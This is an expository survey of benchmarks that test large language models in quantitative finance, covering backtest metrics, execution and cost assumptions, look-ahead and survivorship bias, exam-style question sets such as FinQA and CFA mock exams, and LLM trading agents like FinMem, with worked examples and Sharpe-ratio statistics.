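# Benchmarks for Large Language Models in Quantitative Finance: Knowledge, Calculation and Trading Strategies

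## Quantitative trading, backtests and the measures used to score them

Quantitative finance is the use of mathematics, data and computer code to price assets, measure risk and trade. In quantitative trading, a computer applies the same explicit rule to hundreds or thousands of stocks every day, without anyone having to assess each company. Finding such rules takes financial knowledge, calculation and programming. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do all three to some extent, and researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring) to measure how well. To understand the scores, readers need to know how traders test a rule before they risk money on it and which measures they use to report the results.

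### From an idea to an order

Quantitative trading begins with a hypothesis, for example that a stock trading above its recent average price tends to keep rising. To use it, a researcher has to turn it into a number, then into a decision, then into a complete set of rules. *BacktestBench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Chinese share prices, uses a nearly identical example to distinguish these stages.

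A factor is a formula that gives each stock a score meant to predict its return. For example, the score could be today's opening price divided by the average closing price of the previous five days. The average excludes today because today's closing price is not known when the market opens. A signal turns the score into a decision, such as buying if the ratio is above 1. A strategy is a fixed set of rules, usually code, for when to buy and sell and how much. For example, it could put the whole account into the stock on a buy signal and hold it until the stock opens below its five-day average.

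A one-sentence description of a trading strategy leaves most of the strategy unspecified. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves. It splits a strategy into six choices: which stocks to pick, when to be in the market, how to divide the money, how to limit losses, how to place the orders and what trading costs to count. Its options for these choices combine into about 3.8 million strategies, even before anyone sets numbers such as how many days to average over.

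The researcher then runs a backtest, which simulates the strategy on past market data to see how it would have performed. If she likes the result, she decides how to divide the portfolio's money among stocks. If twenty stocks show a buy signal on the same morning, she might put equal amounts into each, or less into those whose prices swing most. Finally, she places the orders, such as an instruction to buy 300 shares of one company. Traders usually split large orders into smaller ones because a big purchase pushes up the price. Risk limits, such as a rule to sell everything after a 20 percent loss, apply at every stage.

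Researchers can test a language model at any of these steps. Exam questions test whether it knows the concepts, and calculation problems test whether it can compute a return or the price of an option. The model can propose factors, which researchers compare with later returns, or translate a description into strategy code, which they run. It can also place the trades itself, day by day. There is less evidence on the later steps. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 20 trading systems that use language models. The search for signals is a core task in all 20, portfolio construction in eight, and order execution in three. Only two systems cover everything from factors to risk control.

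### The measures

Questions with a known answer need only accuracy:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

BacktestBench counts a numerical answer as correct if it is off by less than 0.001.

A factor needs a different measure, because its purpose is to put stocks in the right order. The usual one is the Rank IC, the rank correlation between the scores of the stocks and their next returns. If n stocks have no tied ranks, and d is the difference between a stock's rank by score and its rank by return, then

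Rank IC = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If a factor ranks four stocks in the order A, B, C, D and their returns rank them B, A, C, D, two stocks are off by one place each. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, and the Rank IC is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and an order unrelated to the returns gives about 0. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes the Rank IC for each day and averages the daily values. Rank IC doesn't account for the size of the returns or the cost of trading on them.

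A backtest produces a series of daily returns, and each of the remaining measures summarizes that series as one number. Suppose an account starts with $100, holds a single stock for five days and earns +1.0, −0.5, +0.8, −1.2 and +0.6 percent. Its value at the end of each day is $101.00, $100.50, $101.30, $100.08 and $100.68.

The annualized return is the return that a full year at the same pace would bring. With T trading days in the test and about 252 in a year,

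annualized return = (final value / starting value)^(252/T) − 1

which makes 41 percent out of this one week.

The Sharpe ratio sets the average return against its variability. Let m be the average daily return, f the daily risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as short-term government debt pays) and s the standard deviation of the daily returns:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (m − f) / s

The factor √252 converts the daily ratio to an annual one because, if daily returns are independent, the average return grows in proportion to time and the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. Here m is 0.14 percent and s is 0.95 percent, so with f at zero the ratio is about 2.3.

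Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low:

maximum drawdown = largest value of (highest value so far − current value) / highest value so far

In the example, the account falls from $101.30 to $100.08, a drawdown of 1.2 percent. The return-to-drawdown ratio, also called the Calmar ratio, is the annualized return divided by the maximum drawdown. In this case it is about 34.

These figures are excellent but provide no evidence of skill. The average daily return is only a third of its standard error, and without the first day the Sharpe ratio drops from 2.3 to −1.3.

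These measures can also be calculated in more than one way. The Sharpe ratio of 2.3 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, as is standard for a sample; dividing by n gives 2.6. Wang and colleagues assume a risk-free rate of 0.01 percent a day, which would lower the 2.3 to 2.2. *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the geometric mean of the daily returns by 252 to get the annualized return, and so would report 34 percent for the week instead of 41. Such gaps shrink over longer periods, but for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 over a full year, the choice between n and n − 1 still changes the result by about 0.002, twice the error that BacktestBench allows. Wang and colleagues had two engineers program the measures separately and accepted the code only when both versions gave identical results on ten samples. The language models they tested did worst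 on the Sharpe ratio and on volatility, the standard deviation of returns.

### What a backtest assumes

The daily returns in a backtest depend on assumptions about trades that never took place. The asset universe is the list of assets the strategy may trade. The fill rule sets when an order is filled and at what price. Commission is the broker's fee, usually given in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Slippage is the difference between the price the trader expected and the actual price. A leverage limit caps the size of the positions relative to the money in the account. With a limit of 2, an account of $100 can hold positions worth $200.

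The same strategy would earn different amounts in BacktestBench and QuantEval because the two simulate trading differently. BacktestBench covers shares on three Chinese exchanges. Its simulation buys at the opening price and sells at the closing price, but never does both on the same day. It trades at least 100 shares at a time, uses no leverage and charges no trading costs. QuantEval fills orders at the next day's opening price, charges 2 basis points of commission and 1 of slippage on each purchase or sale, and allows leverage of up to 2.

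Some simulations model slippage in more detail. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, uses this formula, with a plus sign for purchases and a minus sign for sales:

execution price = closing price × (1 ± [spread/2 + base slippage + κ × own volume / market volume + λ × (high − low) / closing price])

The spread is the gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers accept, and a trader pays half of it on each purchase or sale. The κ term is the effect of the trader's own order on the price. The λ term makes trading more expensive when prices are volatile. Suppose a stock closes at $100 with a spread of 0.20 percent, base slippage of 0.02 percent, a gap of 1 percent between its high and low, and a λ of 0.1. Someone placing a small order then pays $100.22 to buy a share or gets $99.78 for selling one.

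Costs of this size add up for a strategy that trades a lot. The net return for a day is the gross return minus turnover (the share of the portfolio's value that the strategy trades) times the cost rate. One simple linear model in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues traded about three quarters of its portfolio's value a day, which even at 5 basis points costs about 9 percent of the portfolio's value a year. *AutoQuant* (2025), a study of cryptocurrency futures, reports a Sharpe ratio for its signals of 2.71 without costs and 2.05 with fees, slippage and funding payments between holders of the contracts, though the cost-free version also had looser limits on position size.

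Backtest results also depend on the software. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs on the same American share prices. With trading costs set to zero, the programs agreed exactly. At 60 basis points, the highest rate in the study, total returns differed by up to 3.71 percent for strategies with heavy turnover, although the gap stayed below 0.75 percentage points for 12 of the 15 strategies. The researchers also found that Backtrader, an open-source library, silently divides the user's commission rate by 100 by default.

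Trading costs affect some strategies more than others, so they can change how strategies rank. Xue let twelve trading policies, five of them driven by language models, trade the same simulated prices under easy and harder execution rules. In a volatile market with two assets, the policy ranked first under near-ideal fills fell to sixth when orders arrived late and moved the price, while a policy driven by a DeepSeek model rose from ninth to second. The rank correlation between the two orderings was only 0.21, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. But each run had only twelve decisions, and the uncertainty was wide. With ten assets and nearly the same policies, the correlation was 0.85. *QuantCortex* (2026) reports smaller changes in two sets of exchange-traded funds, where ignoring costs, or crediting returns before the trade went through, swapped one pair of strategies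 in each set. Small differences near the top of a leaderboard may therefore result only from the choice of fill rule.

### Look-ahead and survivorship bias

In the five-day example, a simple strategy would be to hold the stock on the day after a rise and cash on the day after a fall. The stock also rose on the day before day one, so the strategy holds it on days one, two and four and loses 0.7 percent before costs. If the programmer is off by one row in the price table, the code instead holds the stock on the days it rises, which are days one, three and five. This version gains 2.4 percent with no losing days, and it runs without an error message.

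The error is a case of look-ahead bias, which means using information in a backtest that was not available at the time. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect by changing one rule at a time in otherwise identical backtests on large American and Chinese companies. In the clean version, the models decided after the market closed and traded at the next opening, and their Sharpe ratios lay between −0.2 and 0.9. When the backtest let them use a day's high, low and closing prices and still buy at that day's opening price, the ratio rose by between 4 and 26. Averages that included data from three days into the future had a similar effect on every model that used them. Other violations had little effect. For example, buying at the same closing price that produced the signal changed the ratio by less than 0.5 in either direction. A leak that adds 0.5 would be harder to detect than one that produces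 a Sharpe ratio of 20, because the gain would look like the result of a better strategy.

The same bias can enter through documents a model looks up. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a search restricted to pages from before 2020 that still returned material shaped by the 2021 events at the US Capitol, because search engines rank old pages by what people clicked on later. Web authors also edit pages without changing the original date.

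The second form of look-ahead bias comes from what the language model remembers. A model whose training data run to 2025 may remember which stocks soared in 2023 when it is backtested on that year, even if the backtest's code and data leak no future information. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls this parametric look-ahead, after the parameters in which a model stores what it has learned, and cites earlier work in which models recited past values of the S&P 500 share index exactly. Starting the test after the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contain nothing, helps but is not a complete remedy, since Kong and colleagues note cases of models that knew of events after their stated cutoff. The problem is worst when the model chooses the trades. Remembering past prices is of little use if the model only has to write code for a rule that somebody else has fixed.

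Survivorship bias arises when a test includes only companies that still exist at the end of the test period. Suppose eight of ten companies gain 10 percent and two go bankrupt and lose everything. The average return is −12 percent, but a researcher who downloads today's list of companies finds only the eight survivors and reports +10 percent. The panel in *When Alpha Disappears* may have some of this bias. At least 422 of its 439 American stocks have prices on every day from 2010 to 2024, as one would expect if the list was drawn up at the end of that period. The comparison between the paper's clean and faulty backtests should still hold because both use the same stocks, but the bias would matter more for a claim about profit. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that 26.8 percent acknowledge look-ahead bias and two papers (1.2 percent)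 mention survivorship bias.

### Fidelity and profit

Any measure of an account's performance can be used to score either fidelity or profit. A fidelity score measures whether the output does what the task specified, whether or not it makes money. A profit score measures the return the output earns, which may be adjusted for risk.

The five days are enough to show how much the two can differ. Two models are asked to code the earlier strategy, which holds after a rise and keeps cash after a fall. Model A codes the rule correctly, but Model B reverses it.

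| | Model A (as requested) | Model B (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Days in the stock | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Return over five days | −0.7% | +1.4% |
| Sharpe ratio | −2.8 | 11.4 |
| Distance from the requested strategy's return | 0 | 2.1 percentage points |

A scores perfectly on fidelity and B fails, but B scores much higher on profit. The mistake is a realistic one. In one FINCosmos session, the goal of the simulated client, played by another language model, was a strategy that bets on short-term reversals. The agent Kimi Code instead delivered one that ranks stocks by how much they have risen over 21 days, and the client was satisfied with it.

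*QuantCode Model* (2026), a study of models trained to write trading code, gives the clearest argument for not scoring such code on profit. Correct code can lose money over a given period because the strategy was bad or the period unlucky. Rewarding returns would turn a test of programming into a search for profitable strategies, and could favor models that depart from what the user asked for. However, a test that ignores profit gives full marks to code that faithfully implements a bad strategy.

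Fidelity scores come in several kinds. The executable rate is the share of generated programs that run to the end in the test environment and obey its rules. For the programs that do run, testers can compare results with those of a reference strategy written or checked by experts. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two:

MAE = (1/N) × sum of |result of generated strategy − result of reference strategy|

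where N is the number of programs that ran and the result may be the annualized return, the Sharpe ratio or the drawdown. Programs that crash drop out of the average, so a low MAE means little beside a low executable rate. The generated strategy and the reference also run under the same assumptions, which takes some of the sting out of a wrong cost or a flattering universe. A profit score has no such protection.

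A generated program's return can be close to that of the requested strategy by coincidence. A program that held the stock only on days four and five would lose 0.6 percent, within a tenth of a percentage point of the requested strategy's result, even though it did the wrong thing on three of the five days. *MintEval* (2026) therefore compares what the generated and reference programs do at each step. Of the programs written by language models that had identified the strategy correctly, 79 percent still acted differently from the reference on more than a tenth of the steps on which the strategy was active.

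Another method is to have a second language model read the code. *QuantCode-Bench* (2026) uses such a judge to catch programs that compile, run and trade but implement a different strategy from the one requested. But when MintEval reused the judge from a recent benchmark of this type, the judge accepted every program that implemented the wrong strategy.

A usable backtest must also do more than implement the requested strategy. Cao and colleagues gave four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, ten tasks in which the agent had to question the client, find its own data and build a backtest. Of 120 sessions, 25 delivered the strategy that the client wanted. In 15 of those, the data also stayed within the permitted dates, and in 14 the trades also came after their signals. None delivered trades from which a program could reproduce the reported returns. Each turn was limited to five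 minutes, and 70 percent of turns ran out of time. With detailed feedback and a memory that carried over between attempts, an agent built on Claude Code eventually passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions each.

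## 2021 to 2024: questions on financial knowledge and calculation

The earliest benchmarks in this field consist of questions with known answers, either about the figures in a company's report or about what a finance student should know. They involve no trading or strategy code. They reflect a belief that a model that knows finance and can calculate from company reports is on its way to doing a quant's work. This belief has some merit, since every factor starts with a definition and some arithmetic, but the researchers were more cautious. *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) aimed to automate the analysis of company reports to help analysts, not replace them. *FinEval* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls academic knowledge the baseline for using language models in finance.

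### Calculating from a company report

FinQA contains 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages from the earnings reports of large American companies between 1999 and 2019. Eleven finance professionals wrote the questions for about $2 per question. For each one, the writer also marked the sentences and table rows that contain the necessary facts and wrote a short program that computes the answer. The programs can use ten operations. Six work on numbers (add, subtract, multiply, divide, compare, raise to a power), and four take the maximum, minimum, sum or average of a table row. A program has at most five steps, and 59 percent of them have only one.

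One question uses a page from the 2006 report of Garmin, which makes navigation devices. The model has to work out how the number of shares vested (passed into employees' full ownership) changed from 2005 to 2006, considering the average fair value of options. The text on the page gives the total fair value of the vested shares as $9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005, presumably in thousands. The table gives the average fair value of an option granted in each year, $20.01 and $9.48. The program divides total by average for each year and subtracts, with #0 and #1 standing for the results of the first two steps:

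divide(9413, 20.01) = 470.4

divide(8249, 9.48) = 870.1

subtract(#0, #1) = −399.7

This calculation is financially doubtful. Most options that vest in a given year were granted in earlier years, when Garmin's options were worth less, so dividing by the 2006 value makes the 2006 number too small. A model that pointed this out and refused to calculate would get no credit.

Chen and colleagues measure both execution accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the program's final result is right, and program accuracy, which requires the program itself to be mathematically equivalent to the reference, whatever the order of the steps. The two can disagree, as in one error they print, on a question about the percentage change in the total value of a company's unvested shares. The number of shares fell from 762 to 713, and the value per share was $42 in both years. The reference program multiplies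 each number by 42 before comparing them. The model left out the value per share and computed (713 − 762) / 762, which gives the same −6.4 percent because the 42 cancels. In most other years its method would have given a wrong answer. Program accuracy can mark a correct program wrong, because some questions have several correct programs and the test accepts only one.

*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions built from 182 financial reports. Each question comes with a table and at least two paragraphs of surrounding text, and about 42 percent of the questions need arithmetic. One question is what share of Microsoft's 2019 revenue came from its commercial cloud business. The text gives cloud revenue as $38.1 billion and the table gives total revenue as 125,843, in millions, so the answer is 30.28 percent. A model that overlooks the units is wrong by a factor of a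 thousand. A numerical answer gets credit only if the number and its scale are both right, and a missing minus sign counts as an error. Answers in words can get partial credit if they overlap with the reference answer.

TAT-QA tested reading more than calculation. In a sample of 100 errors by the researchers' own model, 84 came from picking the wrong figures or missing some, and nine came from miscalculating with the right figures.

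### Exam questions

Other researchers took their questions from professional exams, mostly Chinese ones at first. FinanceIQ has 7,173 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as accounting, banking and securities, according to the *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025). FinEval, which first appeared in 2023, has 8,351 questions. Of these, 4,661 are multiple-choice questions in 34 academic subjects, drawn from textbooks and mock exams, and the rest cover financial text tasks, computer security and tool use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with a weighted average of 72.9, against 85.9 for financial experts and 30.1 for ordinary people. One weakness in the marking is that GPT-4o, which was among the models tested, also wrote the reference answers for the open questions, although experts then reviewed them.

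Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CFLUE*, collected more than 38,000 questions from 15 kinds of Chinese qualification exam. To make memorized answers less useful, they shuffled the options and had GPT-4 reword the questions. Only the two GPT-4 models answered more than 60 percent of the questions correctly. Some much smaller models matched ChatGPT after training on about 31,000 of the questions, so a good score may partly reflect practice on this type of exam.

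FinBen is a collection of existing tests. *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining dozens of datasets and task types, so an average FinBen score mixes very different skills.

English-language studies have concentrated on the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which investment professionals take in three levels. Level I consists of separate multiple-choice questions, Level II groups them around case studies, and Level III adds written answers. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave nine models 980 questions from mock exams. To pass Level I, a model needed 70 percent overall and at least 60 percent in every topic. To pass Level II, it needed 60 percent overall and at least 50 percent in every topic. Level III required an average of 63 percent. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), which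 tested 23 models, set the Level III threshold at 65 percent.

Results depend on the mock exam as well as the model. GPT-4o scored 59.55 percent on Level II in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) but 73.9 percent in the study by Patel and colleagues. Patel and colleagues used another language model, o4-mini, to mark written answers, and caution that such judges may reward longer ones.

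### Finance mathematics

Harder sets require formulas that the question does not supply. A typical example is the duration of a bond, which is the average time until its payments arrive, weighted by their present value. For a two-year bond with a price and face value of $100, a 5 percent coupon once a year and a yield of 5 percent,

duration = (1 × 5/1.05 + 2 × 105/1.05²) / 100 = 1.95 years

Dividing this by 1.05 gives 1.86, so a one-percentage-point rise in the yield lowers the bond's price by about 1.86 percent. A model that skips this division produces a plausible number that is 5 percent too high.

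Option questions are similar. Put-call parity links the price of a put (the right to sell a stock at a fixed price, the strike) to that of a call (the right to buy it at the same price). For options that the holder can exercise only at the end, on a stock without dividends,

put = call − stock price + strike / (1 + r)^T

where r is the interest rate and T the time in years. If the stock price and the strike are both $100, the rate is 5 percent and a one-year call costs $10, the put should cost $5.24. FINESSE-Bench has 544 questions on options, futures and hedging, including this relation.

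*FinanceMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,200 problems that require college-level knowledge of finance, with solutions that experts wrote as Python programs. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 47.5 percent of them, or 54.5 percent with help from a bank of financial knowledge. Human experts would solve an estimated 92 percent. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) corrected parts of older problem sets and sorted its 2,238 problems by difficulty. The easy problems take 1.8 operations on average, and the 238 hard ones take about ten.

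### Where scores stand in 2026

Stanishevskii and colleagues published new FinQA and TAT-QA scores in May 2026. The CFA scores below are from Patel and colleagues, who took ChatGPT's 2023 results from earlier work. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Early score | Recent best | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 61.2 (2021) | 82.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.2 (experts) |
| TAT-QA | 50.1 (2021) | 95.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 84.1 (people) |
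| CFA Level I, mock exams | 58.8 (2023) | 97.6 (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 70 (pass mark) |
| CFA Level II, mock exams | 46.6 (2023) | 94.3 (GPT-5) | 60 (pass mark) |

Models score near the ceiling on TAT-QA and the first two CFA levels. FinQA hardly separates models any more, though its scores seem to leave room for improvement. All 31 models in the comparison scored between 71 and 83 percent, and Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, was only seven points behind the leader. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty reference answers like the one for Garmin.

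The early and recent scores are also not strictly comparable. The 2021 studies used programs to compare answers, whereas Stanishevskii and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each answer was correct. Programs can also differ in how closely they require answers to match. *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (2026) reports FinQA results both for exact equality and for answers within a small tolerance.

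Training data may also include old public questions. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) avoids this by using 321 questions from six Japanese exams held from May to August 2026, after the reported training cutoff of every model tested. Claude Fable 5 averaged 95.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 93.6 percent. Fable 5 had perfect scores on three of the six exams, and its lowest score was 79.4 percent on the exam for tax accountants. Memorized questions therefore can't explain the high scores of the best models.

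*FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, contains 10,198 practice questions for the CFA and Financial Risk Manager exams. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.3 percent, which seems to leave more room for improvement, but much of the apparent difficulty comes from missing information. 2,573 of the questions have lost the case study, table or picture that they refer to, including 141 of the 188 questions that all 17 models missed.

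In the spring of 2026, models had more room to improve in finance mathematics. The best model in the published comparison on FINESSE-Bench's derivatives questions, Kimi K2.5, scored 86.6 percent. Fin-R1, a small model trained specifically for finance, averaged 85.7 percent on FinQA, TAT-QA and a conversational version of FinQA, but only 29.2 percent on derivatives. A model chosen for an options desk by its FinQA score could therefore perform badly.

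### What a correct answer leaves out

These tests cover only a small part of a quant's work. Each question specifies what to compute, whereas a quant has to decide whether to compute revenue growth at all, over what period and compared with what, and there is no answer key for those decisions. The tests also involve little programming. FinQA's five-step programs use numbers that are already on the page, while the code for a trading strategy has to process years of prices, handle missing data and track its holdings. Kang and colleagues built QuantEval partly because earlier tests rarely covered this whole process.

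FinQA also has no questions about when a figure became known. The Garmin figures describe the year that ended on December 30, 2006, but investors saw them only when the company published its results in 2007. A backtest that trades on them on January 1, 2007 has look-ahead bias, even if the arithmetic is correct. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) comes closer, with questions on statements from several periods. For example, a company that reports profits of $30 million after three months and $70 million after six earned $40 million in the second quarter. The study also found that some models confused amounts at a point in time, such as total assets, with amounts earned over a period. Seven models scored between 54 and 85 percent on one group of questions about matching figures of different kinds, even with a hint.

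Accuracy also counts every error equally, although some errors affect a trading strategy more than others. Suppose a strategy ranks 500 companies by a ratio that a model extracts from their reports, and the model gets 95 percent of the ratios right. The other 25 are wrong, and any that are off by a factor of a thousand put their companies at the top or bottom of the ranking. The strategy buys or sells short the stocks at those extremes, so a small share of errors can make up a large share of the portfolio. Even with correct ratios, the strategy may trade so often that its costs exceed its gains, which exam questions cannot test.

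Some newer tests cover part of the missing work. *BigFinanceBench* (2026), for instance, has 928 research questions for agents. About 30 percent of them require more than one source, and the questions have an average of 17 marking criteria each.

### Why researchers still use them

Question sets are quick to check and inexpensive to run. One person checked all 321 JFinBench questions against the exam papers in about 12 hours. Running Claude Fable 5 on them costs roughly $180, and running Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 88.8 percent, costs about $8. Multiple-choice and numerical questions can also be marked exactly, so two laboratories with the same answers get the same score without having to agree on a fill rule or a level of slippage, as they would for a trading backtest.

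These benchmarks are most useful for finding out what a model doesn't know. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't compute a duration isn't fit to hedge a bond portfolio. Patel and colleagues found that the top models made almost no errors in quantitative methods but missed roughly a fifth of the ethics questions on Level II. In JFinBench, most errors came from missing knowledge and few from calculation. When the models could search the web, the best proprietary model's lead over the best open-weight one shrank from 12 points to about four. *FinChain* (2025) goes further and checks each step of a solution, so a developer can tell a wrong formula from a wrong sign or unit.

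However, Lin and colleagues did not close this gap by giving DeepSeek-R1 relevant formulas from a library. The model corrected 505 of its answers but got 538 wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

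## 2023 to 2025: trading agents ranked by backtest profit

A second generation of tests, which began in 2023, has the model make trading decisions instead of answering exam questions. For each day of a past period, the model reads prices, news and company reports and decides whether to buy, hold or sell. A backtest calculates the account balance those decisions would have produced, and the researchers rank the models by return and Sharpe ratio. These tests need no answer key, and they measure profit, which is what traders care about. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) counts 80 studies up to September 2026 that let LLM agents trade in backtests, simulations or live markets.

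### FinMem and InvestorBench

*FinMem* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that trades one stock at a time and keeps notes on what it reads. Daily news goes into a shallow layer of memory, quarterly reports into a middle layer and annual reports into a deep one. Each note has a recency score of e^(−age/Q), where Q is 14 days for news, 90 for quarterly reports and 365 for annual reports. After two weeks, a news item scores 0.37 and an annual report 0.96. Each day the agent adds up each note's recency, relevance and importance scores and retrieves the top five notes from each layer. It uses these notes and its recent returns to decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and gives a reason.

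During training, from August 2021 to October 2022, the agent also saw the next day's price change, so it could note which news came before a rise. The test used GPT-4-Turbo and ran from October 6, 2022 to April 10, 2023 on five stocks with heavy news coverage.

| Stock | Return from holding | Sharpe ratio from holding | FinMem's return | FinMem's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −18.6% | −0.54 | 61.8% | 2.68 |
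| Netflix | 35.5% | 1.41 | 36.4% | 2.02 |
| Amazon | −10.8% | −0.50 | 4.9% | 0.23 |
| Microsoft | 14.7% | 0.84 | 23.3% | 1.44 |
| Coinbase | −30.0% | −0.52 | 35.0% | 0.72 |

The returns are sums of daily logarithmic returns, so the 35.5 percent for holding Netflix is an ordinary gain of about 43 percent.

FinMem beat buy-and-hold on all five stocks, but Yu and colleagues made two choices after seeing test results. They ran the agent with three attitudes to risk (cautious, bold, and one that switches between the two after recent gains or losses) and reported whichever earned the most in the test period. They also chose GPT-4-Turbo over four other models largely because of its results on Tesla from June to December 2022, a period that overlaps the main test by nearly three months. In that Tesla experiment, the switching attitude returned 54.7 percent, the cautious one −12.5 percent and the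 bold one −19.4 percent.

In *INVESTORBENCH*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) turned the design into a benchmark for comparing models. They ran one agent, much like FinMem, with 13 models on seven stocks (October 2020 to May 2021), Bitcoin and Ethereum (April to November 2023) and an exchange-traded fund (January to September 2020). They measured cumulative return, Sharpe ratio, volatility and maximum drawdown, and reported the median of five runs.

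InvestorBench concludes that proprietary models trade stocks best, but its results give little support for this. The column of averages in its stock results covers only Tesla, Apple and NIO, a Chinese carmaker. Over all seven stocks, the three proprietary models (o1-preview, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) returned 27.3 percent on average, less than the 28.8 percent from buying and holding the stocks. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, returned 33.1 percent. The ranking also changes with the asset. Palmyra-Fin-70B, a model trained for finance, came last on Bitcoin with −20.8 percent and first on the exchange-traded fund with 24.8 percent. Either its abilities are oddly specific to certain assets, or much of the ranking is due to luck.

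### The error in a Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate, and another half-year would have given another number. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how accurate such estimates are. Most of the error comes from the average return. If daily returns are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the average of n of them has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of s/√n. Dividing by s to get the daily Sharpe ratio leaves 1/√n, and annualizing multiplies this by √252:

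standard error ≈ √(252/n) = 1/√(number of years)

*Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a fuller formula for the standard error of the daily ratio S, √((1 + S²/2)/n). With daily data, S is so small that the extra term, S²/2, hardly matters.

The annualized Sharpe ratio therefore has a standard error of 1.0 after one year and about 1.75 after 82 trading days, or four months. The uncertainty is still large after ten years, as the 95 percent confidence interval for the American stock market from 2011 to 2020 runs from 0.37 to 1.64. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 1, it takes four years of returns before that ratio is two standard errors above zero. Even then, the measured ratio exceeds two standard errors only about half the time, and raising that to 80 percent takes about eight years.

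FinMem's backtest covered 127 trading days, so its Sharpe ratios have a standard error of 1.4. The highest, 2.68 on Tesla, is 1.9 standard errors above zero, and those on the other four stocks are closer to zero. Yu and colleagues report that FinMem beat the runner-up by a statistically significant margin on all five stocks. But its lead on Netflix was less than one percentage point, and their test does not correct for choosing the best risk setting after seeing the results.

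Comparing two agents on the same stock is somewhat easier, because much of the luck in their returns comes from the same price moves. In InvestorBench's seven-month stock test, the standard error of the difference between two agents' Sharpe ratios is about 0.6 if their daily returns have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 1.8 if the returns are uncorrelated. But most of the differences in Sharpe ratio are also small. On Microsoft, the highest Sharpe ratio of any model was 1.34, compared with 1.04 for holding the stock.

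The simple formula also assumes that returns on different days are independent. Lo found that when monthly returns are correlated over time, the usual way of annualizing can overstate a hedge fund's Sharpe ratio by as much as 65 percent. Calculation mistakes can inflate the ratio even more. In a revised version of *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, Roy, Misra and colleagues withdrew a Sharpe ratio of 4.11. They had annualized returns from dates about 21 days apart as if the dates were consecutive, which inflated every ratio roughly 4.5 times, and had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own. They now estimate that they would need about 862 trading days of data to detect the remaining effect reliably, and they have 277.

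### The best of many trials

A leaderboard adds another problem, because readers look at the top. Suppose 38 independent strategies have no skill at all and each runs for one year. Their true Sharpe ratios are zero, and the measured ones scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best of N such results is on average about

expected best = v × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

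where v is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 38 and v = 1 this gives 2.17, slightly more than the exact value of 2.14. An investor who saw only the winner would think it excellent. If the test lasts half a year, the expected best rises to about 3.

Each combination of model, prompt, memory size and risk setting that a researcher tries on the same data counts as a trial. If FinMem's three risk settings were independent and had no skill, the best of them would show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 over the test period. The real settings share a model and a stock, so picking the best of them probably raises the ratio by less. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, note that a computer can try millions or even billions of variants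 of a strategy, and that the best-looking one often does very poorly on other data. This happens because of backtest overfitting, in which the search fits the strategy to chance patterns in one period of history.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. It subtracts the expected best from the measured ratio, divides by the standard error and converts the result into a probability:

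deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((measured ratio − expected best) / standard error)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The standard error here allows for returns that aren't normal. For the daily ratio S it is

√[(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²) / (n − 1)]

Normally distributed returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and with these values the formula reduces almost exactly to the earlier one. A strategy that earns a little on most days and occasionally crashes has negative skewness and high kurtosis, so its error is larger.

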